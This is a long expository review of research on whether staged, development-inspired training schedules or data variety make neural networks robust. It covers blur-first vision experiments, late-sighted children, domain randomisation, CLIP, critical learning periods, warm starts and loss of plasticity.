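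Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment with the same data and the same type of network. They got the same result but interpreted it differently. The network trained only on sharp pictures did better on sharp pictures than the one that started with blur. The blur-first network did better only when the scores were combined over all levels of blur, so its advantage could reflect practice on blurred pictures. They then added a comparison that the earlier experiment lacked, training a network for the same number of steps on sharp and blurred versions mixed together throughout. This network beat the blur-first network at every level of blur.

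The order of training still had a real effect, since the network that ended with blur scored poorly. But that network had no sharp pictures in the second half of its training and may have partly forgotten how to use them. Its poor score is a reason to avoid ending with blur, but it doesn't show that starting with blur helps.

Some later experiments also found a benefit from starting with degraded images. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, gradually reduced the blur during training and found that their network categorised objects better than one trained only on sharp images. The advantage appeared only with grey images. Jaiswal, Choi and Basura, in *How does simulating aspects of primate infant visual development inform training*, combined gradually improving images with a network that grew during training.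 This network learned faster and generalised better than networks with only one of these features or neither. In both experiments, the comparison networks trained without staged images saw no degraded ones, so the benefit could come from the extra variety rather than the order.

### Children who gained sight late

Some children are born with dense cataracts that leave them nearly blind, and have surgery only years later, when their eyes have largely matured. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a paper on the brain's visual pathways, reports that their acuity after surgery is better than a newborn's and that their colour sensitivity becomes normal within days. They therefore skip much of the poor early vision that other children have. The same paper notes that they later have trouble recognising faces and judging large-scale motion.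 Vogelsang and colleagues would expect this, since both tasks require information from a wide area.

But these children also spent years with almost no sight. The usual explanation of their trouble with faces is a critical period, a stretch of early life in which the brain needs some visual experience to develop normally. On that explanation, the harm comes from the missing experience, not from the sharpness of the first images.

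Comparing patients who had different amounts of sight before surgery can help separate the two explanations. Doctors in New Delhi treated 36 patients at an average age of about 12. Before surgery, some saw less well than a newborn. Others saw at least as well as a newborn, so they had already had a long blurred stage. Both groups had similar acuity after surgery. Over the next few years, both got better at recognising flowers and bicycles, but only the patients who had been through the blurred stage got better at recognising faces. Poor sight at the time of testing can't explain the other group's trouble with faces, because normally sighted children wearing blurring goggles did much better.

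This is the best evidence from patients, but it's not strong. The patients with a blurred stage had also spent years seeing shapes of some kind, so a critical period would predict much the same result. A direct statistical test found no difference between the two groups in how their face and object recognition improved. The groups were small, and not everyone took every test, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

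A second test of the idea involves colour. *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024) examined ten children who had gained sight late. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, these children recognised far fewer objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while normally sighted children did equally well on both. The researchers suggest that newborns must learn to recognise objects by light and dark because they see so little colour, and that children who start with full colour come to depend on it.

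They also trained AlexNet on object pictures in three ways. The version that saw grey pictures first and colour ones later did well on both kinds and coped with changed hues. The version that saw only colour did badly on everything except colour pictures, and the version that saw colour first and grey later was worse on grey pictures than the grey-first version. MIT News presents this last comparison as proof that order matters as well as variety. The comparison does show that variety alone can't explain the difference between those two networks, but not that grey-first training would beat mixing grey and colour pictures from the start.

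*No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* (Wallis and Martin, 2025) disputes the result from the children themselves. Some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, which left little room for colour to help them, so Wallis and Martin used log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. The difference between the groups then disappeared, and the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of between about 3 and 33, depending on the analysis's starting assumptions. One referee did not think log-odds were necessarily the better scale, and Wallis and Martin accept that the conclusion depends on which scale is appropriate. The finding is weak evidence because it comes from only ten patients and depends on the scale.

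Another possible objection is that the late-treated children depend on colour because their sight is still somewhat blurred. In *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision*, Altinordu, Boynton and Fine (2026) tested a similar idea by asking volunteers to find objects in artificially blurred scenes. Blur made the task much harder, but colour hardly helped at any level of blur. This counts against the objection, though a short session with blurred pictures is a poor substitute for years of blurred sight.

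### Training on video from infants' heads

A baby's eyesight and surroundings both change with age. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* describes what head-mounted cameras recorded during infants' daily lives. Infants under three months old had faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, compared with only about 6 minutes for those nearly a year old. Older infants saw more hands, usually holding something.

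Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), trained networks on unlabelled video filmed from the viewpoint of infants aged 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months, using about 40 hours from each age group. The main network learned by filling in hidden parts of a clip, and trained for 5,000 steps on each age group. The researchers then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features to test how useful they were for recognising everyday actions or the way a toy was moving.

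Training in age order gave the best results on all three test sets, and training in reverse order gave the worst. Both used the same recordings, so the difference must come from the order. Age order also beat reverse order in two other types of network, though by a smaller margin. Networks trained in age order did better than those trained on a random mixture of ages, which is what supporters of staging need to show, but the staged network may have seen more varied material. It got a new set of 1.45 million frames at each of the three stages, while the mixed network seems to have gone through one set of that size in all three.

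The youngest infants' videos change slowly and show simple scenes with few edges. Sheybani and colleagues tested whether this explained the benefit by restricting the age groups to single frames, to frames with a similar number of edges, or both. The gap between training in age order and in reverse order shrank considerably. The benefit therefore seems to come from starting with slow, simple material, and a trainer could perhaps get it without infants' videos.

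These tests measured how well features transfer from home videos to other tasks, which is related to robustness but not the same. None measured how much performance fell under a stated distribution shift. Order also mattered less the longer training went on, so the benefit may be small for networks that train for a very long time.

### The argument in four steps

The developmental case for robustness comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

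1. The data a network sees early decide which features it learns first.
2. Those features survive later training.
3. They are the features that stay valid under distribution shift.
4. A staged schedule therefore makes a network more robust than the same data mixed together.

The claim about early data is the easiest to accept. A network that sees only grey pictures can't learn to use colour, and training on blurred pictures did enlarge receptive fields. It would count against the claim if networks with very different first stages relied on the same features by the end of those stages. This could happen if the network's design mattered much more than the data.

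It is less certain that early features survive. To test this, an experimenter could give two networks different first stages, then train them identically for a long time. If they ended up with the same features and made the same mistakes, the premise would be false. The enlarged receptive fields did survive, and according to MIT News the grey-first networks hardly changed their approach when colour was introduced. But robustness to blur, which lasted in networks trained on blurred and then sharp faces, did not last in networks trained the same way on objects. Catastrophic forgetting also gives a general reason to expect early learning to fade. A possible defence is to reduce the learning rate, the size of each change to the weights, as training continues, much as a child's brain becomes less changeable with age. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early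 Visual Development* explores combining a falling learning rate with staged training. It found that moving from blurred to clear pictures helped even with a constant learning rate, although it calls the benefits incomplete.

Whether early features stay valid under shift depends heavily on the shift. Learning from grey pictures plausibly prepares a network for the loss of colour, but it would prepare it badly for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. A demanding test would use shifts that the early stage did not include. Katzhendler and Weinshall did something like this when they reused features from their networks to recognise unfamiliar faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features from blur-first training had larger receptive fields but worked less well than those from training on sharp pictures alone. Supporters can point instead to shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual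 diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.85 when acuity, contrast and colour all improved gradually during training, but only to 0.41 when acuity alone improved.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures also lowers its loss by learning features that work on the blurred ones. Supporters have to add that mixed training would fail to produce those features, or would produce weaker ones. This is possible, because the network might learn one set of features for sharp pictures and another for blurred ones, and never learn to use the overall arrangement when fine detail is available.

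If a mixed network is at least as robust as the staged one, that refutes the conclusion for that data and shift. To give staging a fair chance, Katzhendler and Weinshall trained one network on blurred faces for 250 passes and then on a mixture of sharp and blurred faces for another 500. A second network, trained only on the mixture for 500 passes, was clearly more accurate despite having less training. This is a counterexample to the general claim, but the experiment used one network design, one set of faces and three repetitions, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from other kinds of early stage.

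## The case that variety does the work, not order

When Katzhendler and Weinshall trained one network on blurred faces first and another on blurred and sharp faces mixed together, the second network did better. The simplest explanation is that it was trained throughout on every kind of picture in the test. Some researchers would extend this to learned systems in general. They think a system is robust to the changes its training data covered and to few others. On their view, stages are useful only when a system can't learn from the full range straight away, and once it has learned the full range, the order in which it learned makes no difference.

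If robustness comes from the variety of the training data rather than its order, removing one kind of variation should make a system brittle to that variation, whatever the schedule. And if two systems learn the same examples equally well, the one trained in stages should be no more robust than the other.

### An average over simulators

Domain randomisation turns the view into a formula. Let ξ be one setting of a simulator (its masses, friction, colours and so on) and θ the weights of the network that controls the robot. In a practice run under ξ, the robot can expect to earn

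R(θ, ξ) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E means the average over chance events, r is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for a little less. Muratore and colleagues give the objective of domain randomisation as the average of this quantity over simulators drawn from a distribution p(ξ):

J(θ) = E over ξ ~ p(ξ) [ R(θ, ξ) ]

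In the basic method, the training distribution p(ξ) stays fixed. A curriculum changes the distribution during training, but if it ends with p(ξ), it ends with the same objective, and the same weights maximise it. Staging can then help only by making good weights easier to find, or by affecting which of several equally good sets of weights training finds.

The same reasoning applies to recognising things in pictures. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides what a picture shows into relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises

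E over e and x [ loss(f(o(x, e)), y) ]

where o(x, e) is the picture and y the right answer. If y doesn't depend on e, a network that lets texture influence its answer will be wrong for some textures, and the average loss will count those errors. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore texture.

The idea is older than deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors in 1995 and achieved arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Two years later, Jakobi proposed that a simulation could be very inaccurate as long as a controller learned to work reliably despite the noise.

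### A detector trained on unrealistic pictures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a network that locates an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained it only on crude computer graphics. Every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern rather than a realistic texture, and the lights, camera position and up to ten distracting objects also changed between images. The researchers hoped that, with enough variation in training, the network would handle real images as one more variation.

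On 480 real webcam pictures of eight simple shapes, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. A robot arm using two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. Pretraining on real photographs helped when training data were scarce but was unnecessary with plenty of simulated pictures.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. This table gives the average error on real pictures in centimetres:

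| Training | Object alone | With distracting objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distracting objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distracting objects out of training hardly changed the error on pictures of a lone object but quadrupled it when other objects were present, as the variety view predicts. Accuracy also fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures, but with 1,000 textures, a detector trained on 1,000 pictures did about as well as one trained on 10,000. Tobin and colleagues did not try a staged schedule, so their experiment shows that variety can be enough, but not that stages would add nothing.

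It also raises the question of what counts as covered. Another detector learned to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, and then found it among real food packages in 9 of 10 attempts, although it had never seen the packages. If the random shapes are said to have "covered" the packages only because the detector succeeded, the view can never be wrong. A fair test requires defining in advance what the training data cover.

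### When randomisation transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which domain randomisation is guaranteed to succeed. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds and assume the real world is one of them, though nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap is the reward the best controller for the real world would earn there over H steps, minus the reward the controller from domain randomisation earns. A useless controller could have a gap of about H.

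The first step of the proof shows why a low average loss limits the loss in every world. Suppose some controller loses at most C in each of the M worlds, compared with the best controller for that world. Domain randomisation picks the controller with the highest average reward, so that controller's average loss is also at most C, and its total loss over all the worlds is at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one world, including the real one, is at most MC.

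The second step is to find a controller with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that learns which world it is in. If the worlds differ clearly in at least one observable way, the controller can try the actions that tell them apart, then act optimally in the one it identifies, and the gap grows extremely slowly with H. If some worlds are nearly identical, the controller may never identify the right one, but the gap still grows only in proportion to √H, apart from a logarithmic factor. A task 100 times as long would have a gap about ten times as large, so the average loss per step would fall to about a tenth.

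Adapting requires memory. A controller that remembers how far a block slid on the last push can estimate the friction and adjust. One without memory has to use the same compromise on ice and on rubber, and in the worst case its loss keeps growing in proportion to H. Domain randomisation can therefore produce a controller that adapts to the world it is in, which is more useful than a single cautious behaviour that works everywhere.

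The guarantee also needs every situation to be reachable from every other within a limited number of steps, which rules out mistakes that a robot can't recover from. When the simulator settings vary continuously, there are infinitely many worlds, and the upper bound on the gap takes the form

K / ν + Lε

Here ν is the share of practice runs in worlds within a distance ε of the real one, L measures how quickly the reward changes with that distance, and K grows roughly as √H. Widening the range makes it more likely to include the real world, but also reduces ν. If engineers double the range of each of ten independent settings, ν falls about a thousandfold. The real gap may be much smaller than the bound, but the formula shows why more variety isn't always better.

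Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. First, the real world may lie outside the range used in training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts that randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. The engineers had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised only what they were still unsure of. Second, real motors can apply any force within their limits, but *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) reports finding only bounds that assume a finite set of actions.

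The theory also assumes that training finds the controller that performs best on average, regardless of the method. A schedule could still help training find it, since a robot that faces the full range from the start may never learn to stand up. Widening the range during training could solve that problem and is compatible with the variety view.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The best-known evidence for variety outside robotics comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learned to match each picture to its own caption, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On the re-collected ImageNet test, CLIP models' accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, half the usual drop.

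In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of pictures, their source, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective of matching pictures to captions. The number of pictures was already an unlikely cause, because more data from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

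To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two sets were roughly equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

They then tried the reverse, keeping varied pictures and removing most of the language. A network first learned from about 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then trained as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of them, with labels assigned by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% after a shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the phrases used at test time raised effective robustness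 only by lowering ordinary accuracy, and models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's gained little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training pictures are more diverse. Their experiments show convincingly that the source of the pictures matters more than the other four factors they tested. Their evidence that diversity is the reason is weaker, because they compared whole collections that differ in many ways and did not vary diversity by itself.

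*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP did well on drawings and paintings because it had trained on millions of them. The researchers labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from artwork, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a web collection. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs got 17.8% of artworks right. One trained on a random 57 million pictures from the collection got 39.6%, although it did slightly worse on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with artworks raised the first model's score on art to 40.8% and barely changed its score on photographs.

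The photographs-only model scored far above chance on artworks, so it generalised, but only weakly. On most of the art tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on mixed data, whether they trained on 4 million pictures or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives only an illusion of robustness to new kinds of pictures, because the training data already includes those kinds.

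Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found a somewhat larger benefit from variety. They trained small CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles, keeping the number of pictures about the same. All the models then classified sketches from the same set of categories:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the sketches |
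|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other categories in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories outside that list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on clip art and paintings clearly helped with sketches, so variety can protect against a change that the data did not include. But the improvement over training on photographs was less than half of what training on the right sketches achieved. Adding sketches of only some categories slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that these models learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to a category that had appeared as sketches in training. The X-ray networks that used the hospital to predict pneumonia had made much the same mistake. Variety helps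 less, or even does harm, when the style of a picture predicts the answer in the training data.

### Twenty-five thousand networks

All this shows that variety matters, but it doesn't rule out that order matters too. Wu and colleagues tested order directly by training more than 25,000 networks on four image datasets, with examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random.

The researchers first checked whether some pictures are consistently easier than others for networks to learn. They trained 142 kinds of network, which differed in design or training method, on the same small pictures. The networks learned to classify the pictures in a broadly similar order, especially if their designs were related. Several ways of scoring difficulty also gave similar results. For the main experiments, the researchers scored each picture by how reliably networks classify it when it is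 left out of their training.

They then combined the three orders with 180 pacing functions and ran each combination three times. The best of 180 schedules will beat the average ordinary run by luck alone. To allow for this, they also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best schedule with the best group. No order or pacing function gave a statistically significant gain on this comparison. In one collection, the schedule with the best average used random order. Showing hard pictures first made the networks learn those pictures sooner but did not change the networks' final accuracy.

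The results changed when training was much shorter than the full runs, which went through the pictures about 100 times. With only five passes, easy-first training beat both ordinary training and the other orders. With a single pass it helped even more, but random order with a growing set also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of pictures.

Easy-first training also helped when the researchers gave 20% to 80% of the pictures wrong labels. Mislabelled pictures look hard because networks trained on the other pictures predict different labels for them. When 20% or 60% of the labels were wrong, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled pictures. The gain therefore seems to come from better data, and would not require any particular order. The same pattern held on larger photographs of food, including a web collection whose labels already contained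 errors.

The study is strong evidence against expecting reordered clean data to raise ordinary accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about robustness because Wu and colleagues tested every network on pictures from the same source as its training data. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed that networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly on damaged pictures, so the easy-first and hard-first networks might have differed under distribution shift without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues also only reordered a fixed set of pictures. They point out that their method leaves out more drastic changes, such as gradually sharpening the images, which is the kind of curriculum that researchers who study infants recommend.

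Most later comparisons have agreed with them about ordinary accuracy. Hamdan, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Curriculum Learning for Document Understanding*, trained two models to extract information from forms and receipts, using a random third of the data at first, then two thirds, then all of it. Because the subsets were random, this tested a growing set, not an easy-to-hard order. It saved a third of the training time, but in three of four comparisons it did no better than ordinary training of about the same length. The exception was a text-only model on one set of forms, which scored 0.543 instead of 0.521 (out of 1), with only three runs per condition. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage of easy-first over random order for language models that learn to reason.

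*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) presents evidence that order matters. It compared an easy-to-hard schedule with a constant mixture that gave the same total exposure to each level of difficulty. Average scores could be similar, but the staged system did better on hard items and the mixed one did better on easy items. Reversing the schedule shifted the system's strength towards easy items and often lowered performance.

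Order clearly made a difference here, though perhaps partly because each staged system did best on what it had practised last. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found the same bias towards recent practice in language models, and neither order there matched a uniform mixture overall. Recent practice wouldn't easily explain why the backward schedule here did so badly overall, so this result is still a problem for the claim that order never matters. However, it concerns easy and hard items, not a distribution shift.

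### People manage with less

An obvious objection to the variety view is that no training set can cover everything. A simulator with ten settings and ten values for each has ten billion combinations. Muratore and colleagues note that the computation needed to estimate the average over simulators grows exponentially with the number of settings. Engineers also can't randomise something they haven't thought of.

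Training on varied data does not always help a model with a new kind of data, either. Kempf and colleagues also tested their models on very rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some categories recognised 51% of new doodles from those categories but under 2% of doodles from the others, even though it had seen the others as photographs, paintings and clip art. The neurons it used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for the other styles, so what it had learned from those styles helped little.

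People seem to need much less variety than learned systems do. They can recognise an animal drawn with a few lines, for example. A defender of variety could answer that adults have also seen an enormous range of things, including many drawings. But if people do generalise from less, variety can't fully explain robustness.

People differ from neural networks in their built-in structure and in what they try to learn, as well as in the order of their experience, so stages may not be the missing part. Some evidence suggests that the learning objective matters. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained a robot model on pictures with altered appearance and also had it predict what would come next in terms that don't depend on appearance. The model succeeded on 69% of tasks when the camera, lighting, background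 or image quality changed. It did better on all four kinds of change than a control model that saw the same altered pictures but learned only to copy demonstrations. Neither result depended on a staged schedule.

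## The case that staging can do lasting harm

Several experiments suggest that a curriculum can do real damage. If robustness depended only on the variety of the training data, a curriculum could at worst waste time. In some experiments, a poor first stage left networks less accurate even after long training on good data. In others, a later stage spoiled useful features that an earlier one had produced. Critics who cite these experiments agree with supporters of staging that early training can have lasting effects, but they doubt that the effects are usually good.

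### Blur that lasts too long

In the best-known experiment, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by blurring the pictures a convolutional network was first trained on. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. To blur them, the researchers shrank each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network for 160 passes through the sharp pictures, as many as they gave a comparison network trained only on sharp pictures. If the blur ended early, the network recovered. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, accuracy on sharp pictures stayed much lower, and in the worst case the network made about three times as many errors as the comparison network.

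Timing mattered as well as length. Training on blurred pictures for 40 passes did the most damage during the early period of rapid learning, and almost none late in training. Upside-down pictures and scrambled labels did no lasting harm, and even replacing the pictures with noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that they have no fine structure.

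They also measured the network's Fisher information, which is roughly how much its output changes when its weights change slightly. Fisher information rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving. Networks were most sensitive to blur when it was high. After a long blurred stage, the network relied mainly on its top layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the pictures became sharp. Vogelsang and colleagues had also found that blur has a lasting effect, enlarging the network's receptive fields, but they considered this a benefit.

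Much of the damage may come from the learning rate. In these experiments it shrank by 3% with each pass, so after 140 passes through blurred pictures it was about 1.4% of its starting value, and the network could change only slowly when the sharp pictures arrived. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the harm, then almost eliminated it by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. Achille and colleagues had also found critical periods with a constant learning rate, but that rate was only a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so it may also have been too low for the network to recover.

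The harm also depends on what the first stage removes. Pawlak found that, at a moderate level of damage, changes in brightness did not reduce final accuracy, Gaussian blur and fog reduced it by less than two percentage points, and pixelation and glass-like distortion reduced it more. When only some categories had damaged pictures in the first stage, the network later tended to misclassify pictures from other categories as belonging to those categories. A trainer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

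Resetting the learning rate is one of several choices that can change the result of a staged run. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) point out that many training methods also keep running averages of past changes to the weights, and that papers often don't say whether researchers cleared these between stages. Leftover averages could therefore cause part of a difference that seems to come from the data.

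### Starting with half the data

A first stage can do harm even if there is nothing wrong with its pictures. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on a random half of its training pictures until it stopped improving, and then on all of them. Engineers call this a warm start, and they would like it to work because it saves retraining a system from scratch whenever new data arrive. The network fitted the training pictures as well as one that had all of them from the beginning, but it was usually less accurate on new pictures:

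| Pictures | Half first, then all | All from the start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| House numbers | 93.5% | 93.6% |

A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do damage. Logistic regression, a much simpler method whose loss landscape has only one valley, was hardly affected. This fits the idea that the first stage can leave a network in the wrong valley.

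The schedule resembles the growing training set in Wu and colleagues' random-order curricula. A curriculum that begins with a small set may therefore have a disadvantage that any benefit from its order has to outweigh.

Ash and Adams used a low learning rate and, unlike most trainers, did not artificially vary the training pictures, so their networks were not very accurate to begin with. But Pawlak found the same harm with a higher starting rate and a first stage of 1,000 pictures. Resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely. Ash and Adams also found settings that closed the gap, but training with them took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights bore little relation to those from the first stage. A high learning rate may therefore repair the damage by wiping out most of what the first stage did. That would weaken the case for developmental curricula, which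 depends on early features surviving.

Ash and Adams proposed a gentler remedy, called shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, the trainer multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

new weight = λ × old weight + noise

With λ = 0.6, a network that received its pictures in small batches did as well as one retrained from scratch after each batch, and it trained much faster. Ash and Adams think this works because a warm-started network already fits its old pictures, so the new ones dominate the changes to its weights. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the old pictures, so old and new pictures influence those changes more equally.

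A warm start from a different data set often helped when the second data set was small, but the advantage tended to shrink or reverse as the second data set grew.

### Networks that stop learning

Over many stages of training, a network can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it has already learned.

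Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two ImageNet categories apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

In another experiment, a network learned 100 categories, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. Up to about 40 categories, it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same categories. After that it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Most curricula have only a few stages, so they are more like the early part of this experiment.

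This loss can occur even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. Most units in its network had become inactive. Keeping the weights small reduced the problem, as did continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units.

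Something similar may limit curricula that adapt to the learner. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied agents learning simulated physics tasks. A curriculum that kept returning to situations where the agent seemed to have room to improve earned more reward than domain randomisation, but the agents' internal features were less varied and their predictions of success were less accurate. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the agents learned to predict rewards improved the results without changing the curriculum's rule. This means that a curriculum can look worse than it is because the learner has stopped learning well, though Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not conclude that the curriculum caused this.

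### Early harm in language models

Larger models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Practice on the other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. If P is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the tokens themselves, the decline began after roughly

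T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

language stages. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had 314 million.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together. These models lost plasticity too, so long training seems to be enough to cause the loss, even without staging. One of them lost its early gains after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Staging may have sped up the loss, but the comparison is rough because the two figures use different starting points.

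Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested directly for harm from early training. They trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, they trained each one on either English or one other material (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model got three parts English to one part of the other material. At all three sizes, models that had started with the other material ended with a higher loss on English than those that had started with English.

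This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models that started with English saw more than twice as much English in total. Harwani and Zheng consider the second half long enough for the models to converge, but the largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or little more than one byte per weight, so it might just have needed more English. The models that started with the other material also generally did better on a test that combined English with that material.

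To remedy this, they replaced 30% of the training steps, from the beginning, with steps on a small sample of the English text. This lowered the billion-weight models' loss on both English and the combined test. The change made the staged schedule more like a mixed one, but it also increased the amount of English.

In a separate experiment, Harwani and Zheng trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels before training them on the real task. Narrow networks never fully recovered, even though they were large enough to learn the real task well if they started with it. The harm almost disappeared in wide networks, which relied less on the units that had been most active in the first stage.

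Early training can leave a lasting trace without doing harm. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another, much as international adoption can cut a child off from a first language. It found that the first language left structure in the models that could help later learning, even where no measurable skill remained.

### Accuracy on clean pictures is not robustness

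The critical-period and warm-start experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so supporters of staging can reply that a network may get worse at clean pictures while getting better at corrupted ones, as happened with Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) use this argument to dispute the critical-period interpretation, citing their blur-first networks, which lost little accuracy on clean pictures and made fewer errors on corrupted ones.

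The reply is right about what the earlier experiments measured, but a large loss of clean accuracy can still be harmful. Networks that do worse on familiar data usually also do worse after a shift, so anyone who accepts such a loss needs to show that robustness has improved. A shorter blurred stage may avoid the problem. Achille and colleagues' networks largely recovered if the blur ended early enough, so their result doesn't rule out a brief blurred stage that helps with corrupted pictures and lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

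### When "easy" means "shortcut"

Shortcuts are a more direct threat to robustness. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. A handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so a network could sort the pairs by the digit, the vehicle or both. Four standard networks sorted them perfectly using only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks did not use the vehicles even though a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time.

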